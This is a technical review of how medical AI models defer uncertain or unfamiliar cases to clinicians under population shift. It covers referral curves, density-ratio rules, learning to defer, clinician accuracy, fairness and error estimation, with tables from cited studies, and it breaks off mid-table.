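Most studies of deferral on medical images rank cases by the model's confidence, so their rules don't adjust for how the population has changed. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that deferring more cases this way can make the remaining predictions worse on images from a new population, for both retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

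### Performance that falls as deferral increases

For the retinal task, neural networks learned to detect diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause, from 35,126 photographs taken in the United States. Srivastava and colleagues tested them on 2,929 photographs from India, which differed in patients, cameras and image quality. For chest X-rays, the networks learned to recognize five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, from 191,027 images in one collection and were tested on 22,325 from another.

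Srivastava and colleagues deferred the cases with the highest entropy first, which for a yes-or-no prediction are those with probabilities closest to 50%. They plotted performance on the kept cases against the share deferred and called the result a referral curve. The curve should rise if confidence is a good guide to error.

On new photographs from the United States, deferral raised a standard network's AUC from 0.87 to an average of 0.91 over deferral rates from 0% to 95%. On the Indian photographs, the same network's AUC fell from 0.94 without deferral to 0.91 after deferring half of the cases and 0.82 after deferring 70%. Good performance without deferral on a new population therefore did not mean that deferral would work there.

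More advanced methods had the same problem. A larger network with extra training on unlabelled images from both countries had an AUC of 0.95 without deferral, but averaged only 0.82 across deferral rates. Adding a Bayesian uncertainty estimate, which also covers uncertainty about the network's parameters, did not prevent the drop. Performance fell by up to about 50% at deferral rates above 70%.

### Confident errors

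On the Indian photographs, the network usually had low confidence when it missed disease, so the rule deferred most of those errors. But it classified many healthy retinas as diseased with high confidence, in some cases higher than for any healthy retina it classified correctly. As the deferral rate rose, the rule deferred correct predictions and kept these errors.

Suppose a test set has 500 healthy patients, and the model gives 50 of them the same high scores as patients with disease. It correctly ranks the other 450 below every patient with disease, but is confident about only 100 of them. A random patient with disease outranks a random one of the 50 half the time, so the AUC is (450 + 25) / 500 = 0.95. If the hospital defers the 350 healthy patients the model is unsure about, the AUC falls to (100 + 25) / 150 = 0.83. The false-alarm rate rises from 10% of all healthy patients to 33% of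 those not deferred.

### Remedies for falling curves

Two remedies worked well. Split referral ranks cases predicted to be healthy separately from those predicted to be diseased, and defers the same share of each. This stops the rule from deferring most of the correct healthy predictions while keeping confident false alarms. The other, domain-adversarial training, trains the network to use features that help with diagnosis but do not reveal which population an image came from. It requires unlabelled images from the new population.

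The table shows results for versions of the same vision transformer, a type of neural network. AUCs are averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 95%.

| Method | Retinal AUC without deferral | Average retinal AUC | Average chest X-ray AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.951 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.827 |
| Importance weighting | 0.946 | 0.851 | 0.822 |
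| Split referral | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.880 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.949 | 0.979 | 0.882 |

Neither successful remedy improved the retinal AUC when no cases were deferred, so the gains came from a better choice of which cases to defer. Srivastava and colleagues prove that split referral makes accuracy rise with the deferral rate as long as patients with higher predicted probabilities are more likely to have the disease, even if the probabilities are wrong. However, split referral still doesn't defer the most confident false alarms. Domain-adversarial training reduced the average AUC on the American photographs from 0.931 to 0.900.

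The X-ray results were less consistent. Performance fell at high deferral rates for three of the five conditions, and neither remedy was clearly best for the other two. Besides the mix of images, the labelling also changed, and a density ratio cannot correct for that. Between 46% and 59% of the training cases were positive, compared with 2% to 12% of the test cases, and the two collections used different software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

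Importance weighting is the only method in the table that uses the density ratio, and it performed slightly worse than standard training. With a lower learning rate, it did much better on the Indian photographs but worse on the American ones. These results come from using the ratio to train a network, so they do not measure how well the ratio would select cases to defer.

### Learned deferral and uncertainty for glaucoma

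A hospital could instead train a network to decide when to defer. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two such methods with five that defer when estimated uncertainty is high. They tested the methods on detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed the disease. Both learned methods used a fixed penalty for deferring instead of clinicians' decisions, so they could not learn which cases clinicians handle better.

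Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On test images from the same dataset, it rose at low deferral rates for both learned methods, but began to fall at about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. One learned method mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Balanced accuracy kept rising with deferral for three of the uncertainty methods: one based on the network's predicted probability, a Bayesian network, and SWAG, which estimates uncertainty from how the network's parameters vary during training. It fell for a fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

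Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added random noise. Blurring had little effect on most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more images, while one learned method became worse at every deferral rate. The Bayesian network would be hard to use in practice because its uncertainty estimates were so small that a tiny change in the threshold could sharply change the deferral rate.

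A test with photographs from a camera not represented in the training data was less informative about deferral because none of the models could detect glaucoma reliably. The table shows their performance without deferral.

| Method | AUC, original dataset | AUC, new camera | Sensitivity, new camera | Specificity, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.810 | 0.411 | 4% | 85% |
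| Ensemble of networks | 0.852 | 0.532 | 4% | 97% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.583 | 71% | 21% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 0.606 | 17% | 92% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 0.575 | 29% | 81% |
| Learned deferral, one stage | 0.836 | 0.567 | 58% | 51% |
| Learned deferral, two stages | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0% | 99% |

The evidence that uncertainty methods have an advantage under shift therefore comes only from tests with artificial noise in one dataset. Even the original test set had only about 300 images with glaucoma, so balanced accuracy at high deferral rates depends on a small number of cases.

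### Missed disease among confident predictions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested confidence-based deferral on images from inside the digestive tract. They trained five networks on 837 images with the dataset's most common pixel dimensions, then averaged the networks' predictions on 5,909 images with other dimensions. The AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when they split the images at random. The random split also allowed a much larger training set, so the shift in resolution may explain only part of this difference.

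Keeping only the 25% of images with the most confident predictions raised accuracy from 0.683 to 0.852. The table shows how each type of error changed. Its last three rows are calculated from the reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

| Measure | All images | Most confident 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,909 | 1,477 |
| Accuracy | 0.683 | 0.852 |
| Specificity | 0.845 | 0.985 |
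| Sensitivity | 0.461 | 0.611 |
| Normal images classified as diseased | About 530 | About 14 |
| Diseased images classified as normal | About 1,340 | About 204 |
| Share of "normal" results that were wrong | 32% | 18% |

Deferral almost eliminated false alarms, but the model still missed 39% of the diseased images it kept. About 93% of its remaining errors were missed disease, up from 72% without deferral. Accuracy does not show this because it counts both types of error equally and gives more weight to the larger group, which here was the normal images. They made up about 64% of the kept images, so a model that called every kept image normal would be about 64% accurate without detecting any disease.

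In the study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, almost one in five of the confident "normal" results was wrong. For clinical use, these figures do not support their conclusion that deferral reliably identifies normal cases. The size of the gain in sensitivity is also uncertain, because they elsewhere report the sensitivity without deferral as 0.417.

Correcting the model's overconfidence would not solve the problem. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues rescaled the predicted probabilities using some of the test images. This greatly improved calibration but left the AUC unchanged. Because such rescaling preserves the ranking, the rule would still keep the same images at 25% coverage.

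In a second test, on images of the larynx, the model was right about all of the 25% of patients whose predictions it was most confident in. The test set had only 73 patients, so that is about 18 people.

### Whether a check for unfamiliar images would have helped

A check for unfamiliar images might have prevented the failure on glaucoma photographs from the new camera. If a domain classifier could easily distinguish the new camera's images, a density-ratio rule would have correctly deferred nearly all of them. But the same rule might have deferred most of the Indian photographs in the diabetic retinopathy study, even though the standard network had an AUC of 0.94 on them.

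*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) gives more direct evidence. It compares ways of ranking cases on four types of biomedical image, including a method that DeVries and Taylor designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The table compares that method with the network's highest predicted probability. Each figure is the error rate among kept cases, averaged over levels of coverage, so lower is better.

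| Images and shift | Highest probability | Method for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 23.1% | 23.5% |
| Skin lesions from another clinic | 0.80% | 0.88% |
| Skin lesions of types absent from training | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Microscope images from other batches | 32.4% | 51.4% |
| Lung nodules with an unfamiliar appearance | 12.1% | 20.2% |

The method did better only for new types of skin lesion, and its error rate on those was still close to one half. A density ratio based on lesion type would be undefined for these patients, so the rule would defer all of them. Deferring them would be sensible given the error rate, but a hospital would need to know the lesion type or have a classifier that could recognize it.

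Results also varied between clinics. The method for unfamiliar inputs performed best of those tested on skin lesions from one cancer centre, but did poorly on lesions from a hospital in Barcelona. Bungert and colleagues did not test a density ratio or a distance-based score like those of Heng and Soh, so their results do not rule out a benefit from either.

### Estimating density ratios from image features

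Estimating the density ratio directly from pixels is impractical. Each photograph in the diabetic retinopathy study had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or about 786,000 numbers, while the Indian test set had only 2,929 photographs. In *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024) explain that a domain classifier for whole brain scans would have to be a deep network, which would need many examples from both populations and a lot of computation.

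Lambert and colleagues instead used the features that their prediction model had already extracted. The model outlines brain tumours to estimate their volume, and produces 64 features per scan after averaging over the image. A logistic regression used these features to distinguish the two populations. They used the resulting density ratios in weighted conformal prediction to produce intervals meant to contain the true volume 90% of the time.

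The shift came from changing the mix of two tumour types. Glioblastoma patients made up 30% of the original group and 82% of the shifted group, and the rest had meningiomas. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true volume in the shifted group.

| Part of the tumour | Without weights | Ratios from tumour type | Ratios from image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead tissue | 80.2% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
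| Swelling | 80.6% | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| Tissue that takes up contrast dye | 81.3% | 87.3% | 86.2% |

The image features recovered much of the lost reliability but widened the intervals. For dead tissue, the average width doubled from 6.2 to 12.4 millilitres. Lambert and colleagues warn that the method suits only moderate shifts.

The tumour-type ratios in this experiment are about 2.7 for glioblastoma and 0.26 for meningioma, so a deferral rule that used them with τ = 5 would defer nobody. Comparing a ratio with a fixed τ also requires the sample-size factor, which Lambert and colleagues omit. With 250 scans from the original population and 1,069 from the shifted one, omitting it could raise the glioblastoma ratio to about 12, and the rule would then defer 82% of patients.

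Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, used 256 features to compare 66 calibration scans with 73 test scans. With more features than scans, the individual density ratios are likely to be unreliable. For every part of the tumour, the 95% confidence interval for how often their method captured the true volume included the 90% target. But with 73 scans, such an interval is about 15 percentage points wide, so a substantial shortfall could go undetected.

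Both studies use the ratios to adjust prediction intervals for all patients. *KMM-CP* comes closer to deferral because one version excludes deployment cases with little support in the training data, but its tests used molecules rather than medical images.

Basing the density ratio on image features adds an assumption about what the features capture. According to *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), if two populations differ only in the mix of some variable, and patients with the same value are otherwise alike across the two, the full density ratio equals the ratio for that variable. Image features are therefore sufficient if they capture everything that has changed or, for the τ × e_P bound, everything that affects the error rate.

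Deferral based on the density ratio of a network's features can fail when the network reduces different images to the same features. Suppose 10% of skin lesions at each of two hospitals, A and B, have features typical of harmless moles. At A, 2% of these lesions are malignant, but at B the figure is 20% because B treats a kind of cancer that was rare at A. The density ratio for these features is 1, so the rule defers none of the lesions, although calling them harmless is wrong ten times as often at B. The covariate shift assumption no longer holds for the features, though it may still hold for the images.

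Bungert and colleagues found such overlap in real images. Some malignant lesions from the cancer centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and their features fell well inside the benign group. The model misclassified them with high confidence. A ratio based on those features could easily miss such lesions too.

The choice of features can also change how many patients the rule defers. Srivastava and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell American from Indian photographs using two summaries of the network's features. Its accuracy was 63% before the network's extra training on unlabelled images and 74% afterwards, possibly because that training emphasized differences in contrast and resolution. If the two countries contributed equal numbers of photographs and the classifier's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a rule with τ = 5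 would have deferred about 2% of the Indian photographs before the extra training and 27% after it. Domain-adversarial training has the opposite effect because it removes the differences a domain classifier relies on. If it succeeded completely, every ratio would be 1 and the rule would defer nobody, even when the model's predictions were wrong.

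## Are deferred patients better off with a clinician?

Selective risk covers only the patients for whom the model gives a prediction. Hospital B is also responsible for the patients it defers, so it needs to know the total error:

Σ q(x)e(x) over kept patients + Σ q(x)h(x) over deferred patients.

As before, e(x) is the model's error rate, and h(x) is the clinicians' error rate for the same patients. The total error of a deferral system counts the model's errors on the patients it keeps and the clinicians' errors on the patients it defers. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, treat this total as the quantity to minimize.

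In the earlier age example, a rule with τ = 5 defers 134 of every 1,000 patients at B. Suppose the model's predictions would be wrong for 20% of these patients and are wrong for 5% of the other 866. The table shows the errors per 1,000 patients.

| Who decides for the 134 patients | Errors among the other 866 | Errors among the 134 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 43 | 27 | 70 |
| Clinicians with a 12% error rate | 43 | 16 | 59 |
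| Clinicians with a 25% error rate | 43 | 34 | 77 |

Deferral prevents about 11 mistakes in the second row and adds about 7 in the third. The selective risk is 5% in both, so a hospital that looked only at kept patients would see the same improvement. The density ratios are also the same, since they don't depend on h(x). The bound of τ × e_P doesn't reflect the difference either, since it limits only the first sum.

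Tailor and colleagues give the rule that minimizes the expected total of model and clinician errors. The model predicts the most likely outcome, and the hospital defers a patient when the clinician's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. This rule does not use the density ratio.

The calculation assumes that the model would otherwise decide alone. If clinicians make every decision and use the model as advice, e(x) should instead be the error rate of a clinician who has seen the prediction.

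### Clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases

The clinician can have an advantage over the model when the density ratio is high, because B's doctors may treat 85-year-olds every day even though A's training data contain few of them. This advantage disappears if the patients are new to B as well, as in an outbreak of an unknown disease. It also depends on who is on duty, and Tailor and colleagues note that the radiologist on call may have just joined the hospital or be covering for a colleague.

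B cannot simply use its clinicians' average error rate, because deferred cases may be harder than average for people too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, where people judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers who had labelled the photographs were right about 96% of the time. When 198 people recruited online judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, they were right only 58% of the time without any information from the model.

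The two groups of people differed, and Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong about half of them. But the participants also did worse on the photographs that the model got wrong. Without seeing its predictions, they correctly classified 51% of these, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of those it got right. The model had deferred the photographs because its predictions were uncertain. A density-ratio rule might select patients who are easier for people to assess, but a hospital would have to check whether it does.

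### What people do when a model abstains

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral by combining a model's past predictions with decisions that clinicians made without it. This assumes that clinicians decide the same way after a deferral as they would without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

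The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw only some of the predictions and were told that the model was deferring to them on the rest.

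Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table compares treatment decisions for the conditions involved.

| Measure | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
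| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. This increase was statistically significant, although the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. A density-ratio rule that withholds all of a patient's predictions together would avoid the second problem.

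Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training might help, although the study was too small to test the difference. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for some of the increase. A density-ratio rule would probably withhold many more correct predictions than this experiment did, which would deprive clinicians of useful advice.

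Bondi and colleagues found that telling people a model had deferred could make their judgements more accurate. Each participant judged 20 photographs with each of four types of message. Accuracy was 61.9% when the message said only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when there was no information. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult. When participants saw a wrong prediction without being told that the model had deferred, their accuracy fell to 42%.

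The two experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of announcing a deferral. The clinical study is more relevant to hospitals because it tested clinicians on treatment decisions, but its model withheld only some of the predictions for each patient. Bondi and colleagues withheld the whole prediction, as a density-ratio rule would, but used a simple task with no medical consequences.

Deferral may also change how people use the predictions they receive, and so affect errors among kept patients. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. The AI withheld its advice from some participants on two of the first six decisions, then gave everyone sound advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own expertise highly, 53% of responses followed this advice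 if the AI had abstained earlier, compared with 38% if it had not. For everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

If experienced clinicians responded similarly, deferral could make them more willing to accept the model's other predictions. That would help only when those predictions were correct, and the advice in this experiment was always correct.

### When deferrals exceed staff capacity

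Lundström and Lindvall (2022) write in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* that manual review is typically manageable when it covers only a small subset of cases that the model's training did not cover. The subset may not be small at hospitals that differ greatly from the training hospital. The table extends the age example, keeping A's mean age at 60.

| Mean age at B | Patients deferred per 1,000 at τ = 5 |
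|---|---|
| 65 | 1 or 2 |
| 70 | 134 |
| 75 | 373 |
| 80 | 577 |

Suppose B's patients have a mean age of 75, and its clinicians have time to review 200 of every 1,000 patients properly. As before, the model is wrong for 20% of deferred patients and clinicians for 12%. If the clinicians rush through all 373 deferred patients and their error rate rises to 25%, deferral adds about 19 mistakes. If B defers only the 200 patients with the highest ratios, deferral prevents 16 mistakes. To do this, B must raise τ to about 11, which more than doubles the bound on wrong predictions among kept patients. B could also let the remaining cases wait, but delay might be dangerous for patients with conditions such as sepsis.

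The share of patients deferred can understate clinicians' workload. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one. If deferred patients took five times as long as others, reviewing 13% of patients would take about 44% of the time needed to review everyone. Lundström and Lindvall warn that checking a model's output can add work, so clinicians may not save much time on kept patients.

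### Groups that the rule defers more often

Deferrals can fall entirely on one group of patients. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 2% of A's patients and 20% of B's, and the hospitals' patients are otherwise alike. The density ratio is 10 for the minority and about 0.8 for everyone else. With τ = 5, the model makes predictions for all majority patients and defers all minority patients. B would miss this if it checked only overall coverage, which is 80%.

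If the model would be wrong for 20% of minority patients and clinicians are wrong for 12%, deferral prevents 16 mistakes among minority patients for every 1,000 patients at B. But if the model would be wrong for only 8%, deferral adds 8 mistakes per 1,000 patients, all among minority patients. Those patients may also have to wait longer for a decision.

The combined system can be unfair even if the model and the clinicians are each fair, as Charusaie and Samadi (2024) point out in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. Suppose the model detects 80% of disease in each of two groups, and clinicians detect 60% in each. If the rule defers 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, regardless of disease status, the system detects 78% of disease in the first group and 68% in the second.

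Rules based on confidence can widen disparities in a different way. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested these rules on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the group that started lowest rose less than for the others, or fell. In one text dataset, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group's rose from 77% to 95%.

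The X-ray model's task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as evidence of fluid. The model did worst on patients who had fluid but no tube or other support device, some of whom might not yet have a diagnosis. As it abstained more, its accuracy on these patients first rose slightly and then fell.

Jones and colleagues explain such results by giving each prediction a score equal to the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the scores in two groups are normally distributed with means of 1 and −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. Without abstention, the model is right for 84% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, its accuracy rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 32% in the second, where many of its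 most confident predictions are wrong.

These results apply only indirectly to a density-ratio rule, which ignores confidence. If a group's ratio is above τ, the rule defers all of its patients, including those for whom the model would make confident errors. But if the group with the highest error rate is equally common at both hospitals, its ratio is 1 and the rule defers none of its patients.

Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities by training models to minimize the loss in whichever group had the highest loss. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst-served group as well. This method requires training records that identify each patient's group.

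Rare conditions can pose a similar problem. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which abstention was harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the models' probabilities looked well calibrated overall.

### How the mix of deferred cases affects reviewers

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined whether bias in a deferral rule can bias human decisions. They first applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax.

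Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 79% in the group where they made up 10% of the images, 72% in the group where they made up 50%, and 62% in the group where they made up 90%. People were less accurate on whichever type was more common.

One possible explanation is that people expect a balanced mix, so they doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the groups with an uneven mix, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong, though this analysis was exploratory. The result is the opposite of a well-known problem in cancer screening, where people tend to miss rare targets.

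The X-ray results would not necessarily cause this bias. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, pneumothorax would make up about 12% to 16% of deferred images, compared with 3% of all images. Reviewers would see a more even mix than without deferral. The risk would be greater if a density-ratio rule deferred mostly patients with the same new disease. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven.

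### What learning to defer adds

Learning to defer estimates the difference between e(x) and h(x), which the density ratio leaves out. It requires records of patients' characteristics, their outcomes and the clinicians' decisions. In the standard method that Tailor and colleagues describe, the system calculates a score for each possible outcome and another for deferral, then chooses the option with the highest score. Training always raises the score for the true outcome, and raises the deferral score only when the clinician was right.

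Clinicians' decisions can be hard to obtain. Doctors do not usually record whether they expect a patient to die within 30 days, so B would have to ask them or use a fixed penalty for deferring, as in the glaucoma study. Decisions made without AI can also be misleading, because they would not include the rise in missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found after deferrals.

The covariate shift assumption does not help B estimate h(x). B can use A's records to estimate the model's error rate because both hospitals use the same model, but they have different clinicians. To estimate h(x), B therefore needs its own clinicians' decisions and the outcomes for the same patients, whereas it can start using a density-ratio rule without either.

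B may also need many such records. Suppose the model erred on 20% of 134 deferred patients and clinicians erred on 12%. The clinicians' estimated advantage would be 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. B could not be confident that its clinicians were better.

Charusaie and Samadi extend learning to defer to hospitals that must also limit workload or unfairness. If the only limit is on the number of deferrals, the hospital should defer the patients for whom clinicians have the greatest advantage. Their framework can also limit how often the model makes predictions for an unfamiliar population, which brings back the density ratio. With this limit alone, the system defers a patient when

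e(x) − h(x) + λw(x) > 0,

where λ sets the strength of the limit. If λ is 0.02 and the ratio is 10, the last term is 0.2, so the system defers the patient unless clinicians' error rate is at least 20 percentage points higher than the model's.

The ratio appears because the framework measures accuracy in the training population but applies the limit to the unfamiliar one. If B measured both among its own patients, w(x) would multiply every term and cancel. The decision would depend only on e(x) − h(x) and a constant.

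### Clinicians who were not in the training data

A system trained on one doctor's decisions may defer the wrong patients when another doctor takes over. The simplest solution is to train it on many doctors and estimate how often they are right on average. Suppose that for one kind of patient, the model is right 82% of the time, one doctor 90%, and another 70%. The doctors' average is 80%, so the system would not defer these patients even when the better doctor was on duty.

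Tailor and colleagues instead adapt the system to each new clinician using a few cases with known outcomes. For example, a radiologist could diagnose some old cases before starting a shift. One version of the method slightly adjusts the trained system to fit the clinician's answers. Another gives more weight to the example cases most similar to the new patient, so a doctor's record on skin cancers counts more when the patient has a suspicious mole. They tested their methods on everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, and report that the methods performed well even as the experts' abilities became more varied.

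The choice of example cases matters especially for patients with a high density ratio. In the age example, only about 2% of A's patients have a ratio above 5, so a random set of 50 past cases from A would include about one such patient. B would learn little from that set about how well the new doctor treats its oldest patients, but it could choose more of the examples from its own older patients once it knows their outcomes. Tailor and colleagues also assume that new clinicians come from the same population as those in the training data, which may not be true if B's doctors differ from A's in training or experience.

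## How can a hospital check the rule before and after it goes live?

Hospital B cannot tell from the density ratio whether the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes has changed. It needs outcome data to check that, and once the rule is running, the rule affects the outcomes that B observes.

### Changes that the ratio cannot detect

Suppose patients with a certain heart condition make up 5% of admissions at Hospital A and 2% at Hospital B, so their density ratio is 0.4. Hospital A gives them a treatment that lowers their risk of death to 10%, and the model trained there predicts that risk. Hospital B does not offer the treatment, and 30% of these patients die there. If the records do not mention the treatment, the ratio stays at 0.4. A rule with τ = 5 then defers none of these patients, and clinicians at Hospital B see a third of the true risk. The bound of τ × e_P does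 not cover these errors, because it assumes covariate shift.

B could detect the problem by comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths. Among 50 such patients, the model predicts 5 deaths and about 15 would occur, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. But B would need about 2,500 admissions to see 50 of these patients.

The link can also change over time at a single hospital. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19. The model would greatly overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated.

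A change in coding can have a similar effect. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. It notes that ICD-9 and ICD-10, two versions of the International Classification of Diseases, define some diseases differently. If the outcome is a diagnosis code, a hospital that switches versions can record a different outcome for the same patient.

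### Predictions that depend on clinicians' judgement

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious cause. A blood culture order, like the lactate tests described earlier, can mean that a doctor is worried, so a model that minimizes its average error will use it to predict sepsis. This is legitimate if the order is already in the record when the model runs, but the prediction then depends on a doctor having noticed the illness.

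The problem appears when B runs the model earlier, before doctors have ordered anything. For example, 80% of A's records might contain no culture order, with sepsis in 1% of those patients and 20% of the rest. B has the same kinds of patient, but none of its records contain an order yet. The model gives them all a risk of 1%, although 4.8% have sepsis. The density ratio for a record without an order is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so the rule keeps every patient.

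Yang and colleagues cite evidence of this from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. In a similar test, a newer version's AUC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients, so these drops don't measure the effect of clinicians' judgement alone. B would have to repeat the test with its own model, at the stage of care where it plans to use the model.

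Removing information about testing from the model is not always safe. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays, then tested them on weekend admissions. A network that also modelled the timing of laboratory tests, and which of 21 tests staff had performed, was more robust to the change than models that did not use this information. But the data came from one hospital, and testing habits may differ more between hospitals than between weekdays and weekends.

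### Estimating the error rate before deployment

The earlier method estimates B's error rate by weighting A's held-out patients by w(x), which assumes that A knows every patient's outcome. Often it does not. For example, a hospital learns whether a patient has a raised troponin level (a sign of heart damage) only if a doctor orders the test. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The table shows the same three age groups used to choose τ, with 1,000 patients at A. Here, A records fewer outcomes for older patients.

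| Age | Density ratio | Patients at A | Patients with a recorded outcome | Model errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.4 | 500 | 400 | 16 |
| 65 to 79 | 1 | 400 | 200 | 16 |
| 80 and over | 4 | 100 | 20 | 4 |

The model's true error rate at B is 12%. Weighting the patients with recorded outcomes by the density ratio alone gives 8.7%, because the oldest patients are still under-represented. To correct this, B divides each weight by a(x), the share of similar patients for whom A recorded an outcome. The weights become 0.5, 2 and 20, and the estimate is (0.5 × 16 + 2 × 16 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 12%.

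This estimate relies heavily on the 20 oldest patients, and one more error among them would raise it to 14%. A rule with τ = 3 defers that age group, so B doesn't need those 20 patients to estimate the error rate among kept patients, which it puts at 6.7%.

### The eICU evaluation study

Ulichney and Coston developed an estimator that handles covariate shift and selective labels together. It starts with a second model, m(x), which predicts the original model's loss. B's estimated error is the sum of two averages:

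- the average of m(x) over B's patients, and
- the average of D × [w(x) / a(x)] × (L − m(x)) over A's patients, where D is 1 if A recorded the outcome and 0 otherwise, and L is the actual loss.

The second average corrects mistakes in m(x). In the age example, if m(x) predicts an error rate of 15% for the oldest group instead of 20%, the first average is 10%. The 20 oldest patients with recorded outcomes have an error rate 5 percentage points higher than predicted, and each has a weight of 20. This adds 20 × 20 × 0.05 / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, which brings the total to the correct 12%.

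The correction averages zero if m(x) is exactly right, even when the weights are wrong, and it removes the bias from m(x) if the weights are right. When both contain small errors, the remaining bias depends on the product of those errors, so it is usually smaller than the bias from using m(x) or the weights alone.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on intensive care patients in the American eICU database. They trained a random forest on 1,095 patients from hospital 208 and estimated its error at three other hospitals. They used the patients' real characteristics but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome. About 30% of all patients had a recorded outcome.

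They compared their estimator with simple weighting by w(x)/a(x) and with two methods that each correct only one of the problems. The last column of the table shows which simpler method had about the same typical error (root mean squared error) as theirs.

| Hospital | Patients compared with hospital 208 | Simpler method with a similar error |
|---|---|---|
| 443 | Younger, more African American patients | Correction for covariate shift only |
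| 199 | Similar ages, more white patients | Correction for selective labels only |
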